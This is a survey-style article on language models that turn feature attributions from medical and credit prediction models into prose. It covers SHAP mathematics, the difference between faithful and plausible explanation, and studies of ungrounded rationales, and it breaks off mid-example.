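# Language models that explain another model's predictions: ungrounded rationales and explanations tied to feature attributions

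## Predictive models, feature attributions and faithfulness

A predictive model is a program that takes measurements about one case and outputs a number, such as the probability that a patient with pneumonia will die. Developers fit these models to past records, and hospitals, banks and schools use the numbers to decide whom to monitor, lend to or help. The more accurate kinds are often hard to interpret. A gradient-boosted tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and nobody can tell by looking at the trees why one patient got 0.21 and another got 0.08.

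To find the reasons for a prediction, developers run an attribution method on the model. The method gives each input feature, such as age or blood pressure, a signed number for how far it moved the prediction up or down. In recent years, many developers have added a language model, the narrator, which receives a table of these feature attributions and writes a paragraph about the prediction. The narrator is not involved in making the prediction. Its paragraph can draw on the table, the instructions in its prompt and whatever it learned in training about medicine or lending.

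The main reason to explain feature attributions in prose is that few of the people who need the explanation can read a table of them. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quality Without Usefulness* that reading attribution output requires statistical training that domain experts, decision makers and regulators typically lack. There is some evidence that prose helps such readers. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) showed 68 lay people explanations of credit decisions, sometimes as a chart of attributions and sometimes as a narrative that GPT-4 had written from them. When asked to pick the sentence that best summed up why an applicant got a good or a poor rating, 83.8% chose correctly with the narrative and 33.8% with the chart. When asked which statement matched the explanation, the gap was only six percentage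 points and could have been due to chance. Another reason to use prose is that European data protection rules require "clear and plain language" when an organisation informs people about the use of their data.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit scoring, points out that a wrong narrative is worse than a wrong attribution table because readers prefer prose to tables.

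### How an attribution method divides up a prediction

Most narrators work from SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a payout among players according to what each adds to the team. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the prediction being explained and the base value, which is the model's average output over a reference set of cases.

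Write *F* for the set of all features and *v(S)* for the output one would expect from the model given only the features in a subset *S*. The SHAP value of feature *i* is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the expected output when feature *i* is revealed after the features in *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all possible feature orders that place exactly the features in *S* before *i*. So the SHAP value of a feature is the average change in the expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders.

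As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose a model uses only age and blood urea. Its expected output is 0.11 when neither value is known, 0.16 given the patient's age alone, 0.14 given the urea alone and 0.23 given both. Age adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.09 if it comes after urea. The average, 0.07, is the SHAP value of age. Urea adds 0.03 if it comes first and 0.07 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.05. The order matters because the model predicts a higher risk for an old patient with high urea than the two separate effects would add up to. SHAP averages this interaction into one number per feature, so a reader of the table cannot recover it.

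With five features there are 120 orders, and the count explodes from there, though a variant for tree models, TreeSHAP, computes the exact values quickly. Whatever the number of features, the values obey an additivity rule:

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i\in F}\phi_i$$

where *f(x)* is the prediction and φ₀ is the base value. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They add two more requirements. A missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more, or just as much, whatever the other features are. They then prove that only Shapley values satisfy all three. The proof takes *v* as given, however. Most models cannot run with half their inputs missing, so somebody has to decide how to fill the gaps, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that this choice changes the results, one of several weaknesses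 that attribution methods have.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, another method that is common in this literature. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, the absence of fatigue counts against it, and a doctor uses this short list to decide whether to trust the prediction. Unlike SHAP values, LIME's attributions need not add up to the prediction.

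Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, suits neural networks, where one can compute how steeply the output changes with each input. The method moves the input in small steps from a neutral baseline to the actual case, averages each feature's slope over these steps, and multiplies it by the feature's total change from the baseline. The results add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the case and the baseline.

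### An invented pneumonia patient

The patient, model and values in the following table are invented. The base value is the model's average predicted risk of death, and the SHAP values are in units of probability.

| Feature | This patient | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 0.11 |
| Age | 79 years | +0.07 |
| Raised blood urea | 11 mmol/L | +0.05 |
| Asthma | yes | −0.04 |
| Low blood pressure | 86 mmHg systolic | +0.03 |
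| Respiratory rate | 18 per minute | −0.01 |
| **Predicted risk of death** | | **0.21** |

The five SHAP values come to 0.10, which takes the risk from 0.11 to 0.21. Here is a narrative that is faithful to these attributions:

> The model estimates this patient's risk of death at 21%, compared with an average of 11%. Age (79) raised the estimate most, by 7 percentage points, and high blood urea (11 mmol/L) raised it by 5. Asthma lowered the estimate by 4 points. Low blood pressure (86 mmHg systolic) raised it by 3, and the respiratory rate (18 per minute) lowered it by 1.

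The prose is rather dull, but it matches the table's features, directions, order and values. The sentence about asthma will puzzle doctors, who expect a lung disease to make pneumonia more dangerous, though a real pneumonia model once learned the same pattern. A faithful narrative still reports the minus sign because it describes what the model did with this patient's record, and a SHAP value is not evidence that asthma protects anyone.

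### From the prose to the table, and from the table to the model

If the narrator had written that asthma raised the risk, anyone with the table could catch the mistake. But the attribution method might have attributed an effect of age to asthma, because the asthmatic patients in the reference set happened to be young. A narrative that matched the table exactly would then still misinform the doctor about the model.

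An explanation is faithful to the model only if the narrative agrees with the attributions and the attributions describe what produced the prediction. Comparing the text with the table of attributions tests the first condition. The second requires experiments on the predictive model itself, for instance altering the features that the attribution method ranks highest and checking whether the output changes.

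Researchers who score narratives usually test whether the narrative matches the feature attributions and assume that the attributions match the model. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) measure a narrative against the SHAP table and the other data in the prompt, and note that the score carries over to the predictive model on the assumption that the table is itself fully faithful. He and Martens (2026) adopt the same definition and assumption in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. This approach is sensible as long as readers don't take "100% faithful" in such a paper to mean faithful to the model.

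### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Plausibility is much easier to achieve, and an explanation can have either without the other. For example, the plain narrative above is faithful to its table, but what it says about asthma is implausible. Most doctors would find a narrative that listed asthma among the dangers more convincing, although it would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system in which a separate component, trained on textual explanations, writes the reasons for another model's decision. They write that plausibility dominates in such a system and that nothing guarantees faithfulness. A narrator is such a component, except that it may have an attribution table to work from.

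They consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of it, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, since it has legal consequences and gives the judge no reason to suspect it.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of an explanation's quality. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the predictions with sensible-looking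 highlights, even though every highlight would misdescribe the model's reasoning.

The rule needs a qualification for narrated attributions, because a person with the SHAP table can judge whether a narrative agrees with it. The argument still applies to the link from table to model, and to any survey that asks readers for their opinion of the prose. When Martens and colleagues asked lay readers whether a narrative gave a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction, the answer was yes in 93.2% of cases, which measures plausibility. A sample narrative in the same paper says that a loan applicant "resides in their own house", but the table beside it lists the housing as rented. The error may come from another row, which lists "real estate" under property. Few readers would go back to the table to look for the mistake, because the prose is fluent and sensible.

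An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong somewhere, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of judging an explanation faithful or not. That seems right for the link between attributions and model. The available tests of that link are only proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still describes this as an open problem. The link between narrative and table can be held to a stricter standard, because the narrator either reports the plus or minus sign next to asthma correctly or does not.

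### What the table can confirm

A livelier narrator than the one above might have written, "Her blood urea of 11 mmol/L raised the estimated risk by 5 points, probably because failing kidneys often accompany severe infection." This sentence contains three claims that need different evidence.

The statement that urea raised the estimate by 5 points is a claim about the attributions, and it can be checked fully against the table. Claims about order ("the most important factor was age") are also claims about the attributions, and so is the mere mention of a feature. If the narrator mentions a smoking history that has no row in the table, that is the same kind of error as misstating an attribution.

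The statement that her urea was 11 mmol/L describes the patient and is not, strictly speaking, part of SHAP. But developers commonly put the measured values in the prompt next to the attributions, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues count them towards faithfulness. The table can confirm any value it contains, but checking that she is a woman requires the medical record. Comparative words such as "high" or "larger" are harder to check because they only make sense against a norm, and a table of one patient's values contains no norm unless somebody has supplied it. In the invented table, the words "raised" and "low" in the row labels provide one.

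In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem with a model that detects malicious PDF files. Their sample texts for one set of narratives contained phrases like "the larger file size", and the language model they used as a grader gave the generated narratives zero for accuracy. They suspected that the grader marked the comparisons as false because it had no information on how large such files usually are. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues include each feature's average over the training data in the table, which removes much of the problem.

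The remark about failing kidneys is an added reason that the narrator supplied from general knowledge, and nothing in the table can confirm or refute it. A textbook or a specialist can answer whether the remark is true, but people easily confuse that question with whether it has anything to do with the prediction. A boosted tree contains thresholds on the urea value but no representation of kidneys. The word "because" nonetheless invites the reader to take a medical claim, which may be correct, as the basis of the model's prediction, and the remark then becomes an ungrounded rationale.

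Added reasons are most dangerous when the attribution is odd. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, who call them assumptions, imagine a SHAP table that misleadingly suggests exercise is bad for health. A narrator told to explain each contribution has to supply a reason for that too. Given an attribution of −0.04 for asthma, it might suggest that inhaled drugs protect the lungs, and the reader would miss the one sign that something in the data needed a closer look.

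### From summaries to stories

Researchers were putting attributions into words before the current language models existed. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, turned LIME output into text. People rated the version with the text above the one without it, but the results of comprehension tests were less clear.

In *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei trained language models to describe feature attributions in words. They collected attributions for models on 40 data sets, made with SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and a fourth method, and asked eight computer scientists to describe the charts. The scientists wrote 700 descriptions, but only 469 passed a manual check that they reported the chart accurately and answered the set questions, so the task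 is evidently not trivial for people either. The researchers used these 469 descriptions to fine-tune T5 and BART, two pre-trained language models much smaller than GPT-4.

Their design left hardly any room for added reasons. Before the language model received the attributions of a wine classifier, software replaced "sulphates" and "alcohol" with codes such as F4 and F6, and it restored the real names only after the text was finished. Without the names, the model could not speculate about wine, but it could still misread the numbers. In a check of 30 test cases, between 25% and 42% of the sentences from the various BART versions contained an error or made no sense. The rate was 3% to 22% for sentences about the most influential features, and half or more for sentences about unnamed groups, such as "all the remaining features".

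Martens and colleagues used GPT-4, without any training, to write what they named SHAPstories. In the prompt, they described the data set and the features, explained SHAP, gave the prediction and the table of values, and asked for a "plausible, fluent story" about why the model could have made the prediction. The story was to have at most eight sentences and cover only the largest attributions. In a narrative about a pupil whom a model expected to fail mathematics, GPT-4 wrote that a short journey to school and extra paid classes "hint at an effort to improve academically". The only information about the journey in the table was that it took less than fifteen minutes. Five of the data scientists in the surveys objected that the stories rested on assumptions that were not necessarily correct, and one complained of "postulating beyond the facts". Martens and colleagues accepted this as a limitation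 and added that people do the same when they turn attributions into a story.

Some researchers now use the word "narrative" only for text of this sort. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) contrasts narratives, which have a story-like structure and relate features to the decision as cause and effect, with earlier "descriptions" that restated the attribution scores in sentences. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) notes that a test of agreement with the attributions does not distinguish narratives from descriptions. A bare restatement and an inventive story can therefore get the same score on such a test.

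Some researchers tried to use the newer models to restate feature attributions without adding a story. Zeng and Zhu (2024), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of SHAP Values Using Large Language Models*, say their pipeline translates SHAP values into plain language without losing accuracy, but they report no error count to support this. Their own example, about passengers of the *Titanic*, adds a remark on historical survival rates in first class. The Explingo system of Zytek and colleagues stays closer to the attributions it receives. GPT-4o is given a list such as "living area, 2,090 square feet, +16,382" and writes that the living space increases the predicted house price by about $16,400. A few handwritten samples set the style, and a separate grader can reject a poor narrative, in which case the user gets the ordinary chart. But one of the suggested handwritten samples calls a neighbourhood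 a "prime location", a judgement that no attribution contains.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, writing in the same month, instead used a prompt that requires the narrator to suggest briefly why each feature could have contributed as it did. They had these added reasons extracted and scored separately from the claims about the table.

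## Rationales written without the model's attributions

Some developers leave out the attribution table and give the language model only the patient's record and the predictive model's output, which may be a score or just a label, then ask for the reasons. This is easy to build because it requires no attribution method, and it works even with a commercial model that returns only a score. The design is also used outside medicine. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026), the prompt describes an environment and its current state and includes a question about the decision to take there, and software converts the reply into a yes, a no or a ranking.

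A rationale written without attributions reads much like one based on them. But the prompt contains nothing about how the predictive model got from the record to the output, so the language model can explain that step only from general knowledge.

### Two models with the same output

The earlier model, which we can call model A, estimated the invented pneumonia patient's risk of death at 21%. Suppose another hospital uses model B, which has the same base value and also estimates her risk at 21%, but for different reasons.

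| Feature | This patient | SHAP value in model A | SHAP value in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Age | 79 years | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Raised blood urea | 11 mmol/L | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Asthma | yes | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| Low blood pressure | 86 mmHg systolic | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Respiratory rate | 18 per minute | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| **Predicted risk of death** | | **0.21** | **0.21** |

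In model A, age mattered most and asthma lowered the estimate. In model B, asthma raised the estimate by more than all other features combined. A narrator given only the record and the score receives an identical prompt for both models. It is wrong about model A if it writes that asthma raised the risk, wrong about model B if it writes that asthma lowered it, and omits model B's main reason if it leaves asthma out.

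Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, but this doesn't improve the narrator's average accuracy. If the narrator writes "asthma raised the risk" with probability *p* and "asthma lowered the risk" with probability *q*, it is right about model B with probability *p* and about model A with probability *q*. Since *p* + *q* cannot exceed 1, its average accuracy over the two models is at most one half, no better than a coin flip. A larger language model or a more careful prompt doesn't change this limit, because the input lacks the information that distinguishes the two models.

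By this argument, a rationale isn't guaranteed to be right, but an individual one may be. Predictive models learn from real patients, so they often pick up relationships that are also in textbooks, and a narrator that mentions age and urea would have the direction right for both models here. The reader, however, can't tell which rationales are right. A rationale is most likely to be wrong where the model has learned something odd, such as model A's minus sign for asthma, which is also when a doctor most needs an explanation.

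The text may also be useful as a medical summary. A doctor can check the statement "She is 79, with high urea and low blood pressure, and all three are associated with death from pneumonia", which makes no claim about any model. It becomes an ungrounded rationale when it appears under the heading "Reasons for this score".

### How often the rationale picks the right features

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested whether language models could identify the features behind a credit-risk prediction without seeing the model's attributions. They trained a logistic regression and XGBoost, a gradient-boosted tree model, on the same LendingClub loans to predict default from 24 features. Three language models then received an applicant's features, the predicted probability and the loan's actual outcome, and had to name the four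 features that mattered most. Geng and colleagues chose four because explanations of credit decisions usually give only a few main reasons. They compared the answers with XGBoost's SHAP values and with the logistic regression's coefficients, each multiplied by the applicant's value for that feature.

Four features picked at random from 24 would match 17% of the reference list on average. The table gives the average match over about 500 loans, first with no examples in the prompt and then with two example applicants and their correct rankings.

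| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Without examples, the language models got at most 23% of the features right. Some results were well below chance, which suggests that the language models relied on consistent assumptions about what matters in lending, and that these did not match the predictive models. Geng and colleagues also suspect that the answers came from general ideas about credit risk.

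The two examples helped because they contain information about the predictive model. They helped more with the logistic regression, whose important features vary less from one applicant to the next, according to Geng and colleagues. When the prompt contained the applicant's own ranking, the language models only had to copy it, and their only error in 3,000 outputs was one wrong feature name.

The language models had access to the loans' outcomes, which the predictive models did not have when they scored the loans, so the rationales may explain the default instead of the prediction. The comparison also covers only which features matter. A language model could name the right feature, get the direction of its effect wrong and still score a match.

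### A rationale for either outcome

The record of a seriously ill patient usually contains both good and bad signs, so a language model can find support for almost any label it is asked to explain. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) deliberately used this to train a language model to set out the evidence on both sides before predicting death or sepsis in intensive care. To make the training examples, they gave a stronger model each patient's record once for every possible outcome. In one prompt, they told it to assume that the patient would die in hospital and to list only the features that supported this. In another, they did the same for survival. They forbade invented data and any mention of the opposite outcome, and allowed a blank answer if there was no supporting evidence.

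A language model that has to justify a predictive model's label of "death" would argue for survival if someone switched the label. A convincing rationale is therefore weak evidence that the label is correct, and no evidence of how the predictive model arrived at it.

Jang and colleagues also include two answers that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave about the same patient. The answer predicting death stresses that she still needed 40% to 50% oxygen after 44 hours and that her platelets had fallen from 162 to 118. The answer predicting survival stresses that she had come down quickly from 100% oxygen to about 40%, and calls the low platelets mild. One mentions that her lactate rose early on and the other that it stayed below 2 mmol/L, and both can be true. Although gpt-oss-120b was making the prediction itself rather than narrating another model's, the answers show how easily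 the same measurements can support opposite conclusions.

Checking such a text against the record would not reveal the problem. Jang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 check 1,000 outputs of their finished model, each containing a rationale for each outcome. GPT-5.1 flagged only 1.3% of them for referring to a feature or value that was not in the record.

The finished model makes its own predictions, so Jang and colleagues could test whether its rationales were faithful. They erased the measurements that the rationale for the predicted outcome relied on and ran the model again. The more they erased, the less the new predictions agreed with the old ones, while erasing the same number of random measurements made almost no difference. Developers could test a narrator the same way, by erasing the evidence it cites and rerunning the predictive model. But the narrator's text played no part in the prediction,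 so nothing in the design makes a good result likely.

In a small comparison, two clinicians rated explanations for 30 patients. Rationales that GPT-5.1 wrote alongside its own predictions received the highest average rating, 4.68 out of 5. The TRIAGE model's explanations averaged 4.48, although it predicted deaths considerably better than GPT-5.1. A list of attributions from STraTS, a neural network for intensive care records, received the lowest average, 3.07.

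One published example may help explain why the attributions did so badly. For a patient who died, the Integrated Gradients attributions had a very high white cell count and very high urea counting towards survival. This is medically wrong, but it may accurately describe what STraTS did, or it may be an error of the attribution method. A rationale based on the record alone would have presented both findings as signs of a higher risk of death, and nobody would have noticed anything to investigate.

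### Justifying a referral

*SHIELD* (Alili, McKane and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind for cancer that has spread to the long bones of the arms and legs. These bones can break, and patients often see an orthopaedic surgeon too late. The system uses a version of RadBERT, a language model for radiology text, further trained to sort reports into "no referral", "referral" and "high-risk referral". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, then writes the explanation from the full report and the predicted class, with a different instruction for each class. For "no referral", Llama is told to give findings that would support not referring the patient. For "high-risk referral", it is told to give findings that suggest an emergency referral because of the risk of fracture.

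Alili and colleagues write that their goal was to see whether the rationales match clinicians' reasoning, "rather than to explain the internal mechanics" of the classifier. They accordingly compared Llama's terms with an orthopaedic specialist's. The specialist supplied 74 terms, Llama's explanations contained 199, and 13 were in both lists. To catch different wordings of the same idea, they also used a biomedical language model to score the similarity of the remaining terms. "Permeation through the lateral cortex" scored 0.947 against "transcortical permeation", which is the same finding, but "soft tissue mass" scored 0.85 against "marrow infiltration", which is a different finding in a different tissue.

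Elsewhere the paper goes further and presents the explanations as a way for clinicians to understand why the system prioritised a case, and as a review of the cues "underlying the automated decisions". A comparison of vocabularies cannot support that, because it didn't involve RadBERT. RadBERT also processes a report differently from Llama. It classifies overlapping pieces of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and software then averages the probabilities. Testing whether the phrases that Llama cites mattered would require deleting them and checking whether the predicted class changes.

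The instructions are a particular problem when RadBERT is wrong, because they have Llama justify the predicted class without checking whether it is correct. In a test on 84 reports, RadBERT never confused a referral with "no referral", but it rated 4 of 29 ordinary referrals as high-risk and 5 of 18 high-risk cases as ordinary. For the 4 overrated reports, Llama would have to find signs of an emergency that the annotators had not seen. For the 5 underrated ones, it would have to explain why the patient should see a surgeon, using a prompt that doesn't mention fractures.

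The example in the paper is easy because the report explicitly states that the patient's hip has fractured through diseased bone. Llama quotes this sentence and several others about bone lesions, all of which a surgeon could find in the report within seconds. The quotes are useful to the reader, but they would be equally useful if RadBERT's prediction had depended on something else.

### Letting the language model query the classifier

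The two-models argument assumes that the narrator sees one output for one record. If it could also get a prediction for the same patient without asthma, model A's risk estimate would presumably rise and model B's would fall, and the narrator could tell the models apart. SHAP and LIME also work by comparing outputs for altered inputs, so a language model with this access could in principle work out attributions itself.

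*In-Context Explainers* (2023), by Kroeger and colleagues, was an early attempt to use language models as explainers. They put a few samples of the task in the prompt and reported that language models could explain other predictive models about as well as the standard attribution methods. Geng and colleagues object that the features in that study had no real-world meaning, so it mostly tested how language models handle symbols. This makes the study a weaker guide to lending or medicine. However, meaningless features also prevent a language model from relying on textbook knowledge.

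Zhou, Saha and colleagues reported a much less favourable result in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (June 2026). Their predictive model, based on BioLinkBERT, classifies medical studies by whether they are methodologically rigorous. They selected 200 studies, deliberately including many for which the model's predictions were uncertain, and had GPT-4o assign a signed number to every token in the text.

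GPT-4o could call a function that hides chosen tokens and returns the classifier's new output. It first defined "importance" and hid each token separately. Then, in ten rounds, it chose 10 to 30 combinations of tokens to hide, with access to all the earlier results. Finally, it reconsidered its definition based on the results and gave the attributions in batches of 20. In one version, it saw the study's tokens and the criteria for rigour, and in the other it saw only the tokens' positions.

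Zhou and colleagues scored the attributions by hiding the tokens in order of importance and watching the predicted probability of rigour, *P*. If a method says that certain tokens raised the probability, hiding them should lower it, and the reverse for tokens that supposedly lowered it. The score is the average change in the expected direction:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K_p+K_n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K_p}\bigl[P(x)-P(x^{(i)})\bigr]+\sum_{j=1}^{K_n}\bigl[P(x^{(j)})-P(x)\bigr]\right)$$

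Here *x* is the original text, and *K*ₚ and *K*ₙ are the numbers of tokens with positive and negative attributions. The text *x*⁽ⁱ⁾ is *x* without its top *i* positive tokens, and *x*⁽ʲ⁾ is *x* without its top *j* negative tokens. AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve.

| Method | All tokens | Positive tokens | Negative tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
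| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, with the tokens | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

GPT-4o's attributions were barely useful. The negative values in the last column mean that hiding tokens it had marked as evidence against rigour made the study look less rigorous. Zhou and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o had swapped the positive and negative signs, but reversing them all made the overall scores worse. Its attributions also barely correlated with those of SHAP or Integrated Gradients (at most 0.032), while those two methods correlated moderately with each other (0.367). GPT-4o counted the word "pilot" in favour of rigour, contradicting both methods and the criteria that human appraisers use.

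GPT-4o had enough information. It saw the effect of hiding each token and of hiding 100 to 300 combinations of tokens, whereas SHAP needed only 86 altered texts for an input of 512 tokens. In nearly every case, GPT-4o defined a token's importance as the change in the predicted probability when that token is hidden, sometimes with an adjustment. The first round of results already contained this change for each token, so copying out those numbers would have produced much of the answer. GPT-4o evidently failed to keep track of several hundred numbers, which a few lines of ordinary code can do without error. It was also the slowest method and cost about a dollar per study.

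This result comes from one set of prompts, without worked examples, given to a 2024 language model, and later models may well do better. The score is only a proxy for faithfulness, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, but a gap of 0.2 is hard to explain by the choice of measure.

A language model's rationales can be unreliable even when it makes the prediction itself. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had three language models decide whether two database records describe the same thing and score the features behind their own decisions. Over ten data sets, these self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. Established methods that alter the input did much better, but they need many calls to the language model. Teofili and colleagues therefore searched for explanations by altering the input, starting with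 the features named in the self-explanations. This produced explanations about as good as those of the established methods, with as little as a tenth of the computation. A narrator's rationale could likewise suggest which features to test first in a separate predictive model.

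## Attributions as the language model's input in clinical systems

A narrator can distinguish model A from model B when its prompt includes the attribution table, because the table shows that asthma lowered the estimate in one and raised it in the other. Several clinical research groups have built systems this way. Some mistakes in these systems' narratives can come from the code that turns the table into a prompt rather than from the language model.

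### From the attribution table to the prompt

Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, describe the steps most clearly. Their system, CLARITY-AI 2.0, uses a gradient-boosted tree model with 40 features to label each heartbeat in a wearable device's electrocardiogram (ECG) as "normal" or "anomaly". Software then writes a prompt containing the label, the tree model's confidence, the base value and the features with the largest SHAP values. For each of these features, the prompt gives the name, measured value, SHAP value and direction.

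The developer first has to know the unit of the attributions. The values for the invented pneumonia patient are in units of probability, so a narrator can write that age added 7 percentage points. The SHAP values in CLARITY-AI, like those of many tree-based classifiers, are in log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, a SHAP value of +0.5 raises an 11% risk to 17% but a 50% risk to 62%. A narrator that receives "+0.5" next to a confidence of 92% could easily write that the feature added 50 percentage points. To prevent this error, the developer can compute SHAP values for the probability or tell the narrator to report only the direction and rank of each feature's effect.

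The attribution method also limits what a narrator can correctly write. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* (Wang, Jian and Wu, 2026) predicts which patients will have poorly controlled pain after abdominal surgery. It describes its attributions as SHAP-based, but computes them by replacing one feature at a time with a randomly permuted value and recording the change in the prediction. These changes need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value. In the earlier example with two features, the expected output was 0.23 with both age and urea known. It falls by 0.09 without age and by 0.07 without urea. These changes add up to 0.16, but the prediction is only 0.12 above the base value, because the sum counts the interaction between age and urea twice. A narrator can therefore report each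 change separately, but cannot correctly present them as shares of the total.

Next, software sorts the features by the absolute size of their attributions and keeps the top few. CLARITY-AI keeps three to five. A sort by signed value would put the features that lowered the risk at the bottom, where the cut would remove them. The cut keeps the narrative short, but the remaining features no longer account for the whole prediction. If *T* is the set of features that the software keeps, the missing part is

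$$r=f(x)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in T}\phi_i$$

For the pneumonia patient in model A, keeping three features leaves *r* = 0.02. Keeping only two gives *r* = −0.02 and drops asthma, the one feature a doctor would want to ask about. With dozens of features, the omitted ones can together outweigh any feature on the list. For example, thirty attributions of +0.005 add up to 0.15, about twice the attribution for age. Adding a line for the combined effect of all other features makes the numbers add up, but the reader still doesn't learn which features they are.

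A feature can also rank too low to be included because another feature shares its credit. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) presents MedROAD V3, which uses 86 numerical features to predict deterioration in cardiac intensive care every five minutes. Two of the features were supposed to measure different aspects of record-keeping, but a programming error made them identical. SHAP divides the credit between them, so each ranks lower than a single feature would.

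The software then attaches the patient's measured value to each feature, so that the narrator doesn't have to invent one. Preferably, it also attaches a reference value, because otherwise the narrator has to guess whether the measured value is high. It will often guess correctly for blood urea, which textbooks cover, but it has much less to go on for some of CLARITY-AI's features, such as the energy of the ECG signal in a certain frequency band.

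Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, put the most context into the prompt. Using 42,464 visits to one American medical centre, they trained an XGBoost model to predict whether a patient with a mental health condition would return to the emergency department within 30 days. The language model receives the ranked SHAP values, the patient's characteristics, statistics on the whole cohort, and the probability thresholds that separate low from high risk. It can write, for example, that a patient's four visits in the past two months are well above the average of 1.03.

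Averages can mislead as well. The number of recent visits in this cohort goes up to 52, with a standard deviation of 2.75, so some very frequent visitors pull the average up. A patient with one recent visit looks average but has probably had more than most patients. A percentile would avoid this problem. The average emergency patient also isn't healthy, since systolic blood pressure was normal in only 28% of the visits.

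With the thresholds in its input, the narrator doesn't have to guess what counts as a high risk. In Boulanger's data, only 4.4% of the five-minute windows are followed by deterioration within 12 hours, and his revised threshold for an alert is a predicted risk of 15.3%. Without this information, a narrator might describe a risk just above the threshold as low even though the system raises an alert. The label can still be wrong when the threshold is given. Ahmed and colleagues' model identifies only 34% of the patients who return, so for most of those who come back, the narrative would have explained why their risk was low.

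Finally, software puts the column names and signs into words. MedROAD V3's code described every feature that measured a change as "rising", whatever its sign. The prompt therefore described falling levels of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, as rising, and a language model that followed the prompt exactly would have reported the opposite of the laboratory result. Developers have to distinguish the direction of the measurement from the direction of its effect on the prediction. "Blood pressure: up 0.03" could mean either, whereas "systolic blood pressure 86 mmHg, raised the estimated risk by 3 points" is clear.

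The same code removed the prefixes that identified some features as facts about record-keeping. The length of stay in intensive care appeared only as "icu los", with nothing to show the narrator that it wasn't a measurement of the patient. Such a feature had the largest attribution in 42% of the windows that triggered an alert, and an indicator of a missing measurement had the largest in another 23%. But the prompt asked for physiological drivers, and the narratives named the strongest driver in only 45% of cases. Boulanger does not treat this figure as a measure of faithfulness, because leaving out the length of stay may have been the better response to that request. He has since corrected the labels and told the narrator to identify record-keeping features as such, but he has not repeated the evaluation.

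Ahmed and colleagues had a similar problem with missing data. Exercise was "Unclear/Other" in 60% of visits, and home environment was "Unclear/Other" in 69%. Both categories were among the top SHAP contributors, and they warn that this probably reflects gaps in the records. A language model that receives "home environment: unclear" as a risk factor may well write about unstable housing. The label "home environment: not recorded" is less likely to cause this mistake.

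After all these steps, the data in the prompt for the pneumonia patient might look like this (the reference values are invented too):

> Predicted risk of death: 21%. Average prediction: 11%. Alert threshold: 20%.
>
> 1. Age: 79 years (median 66). Raised the estimate by 7 points.
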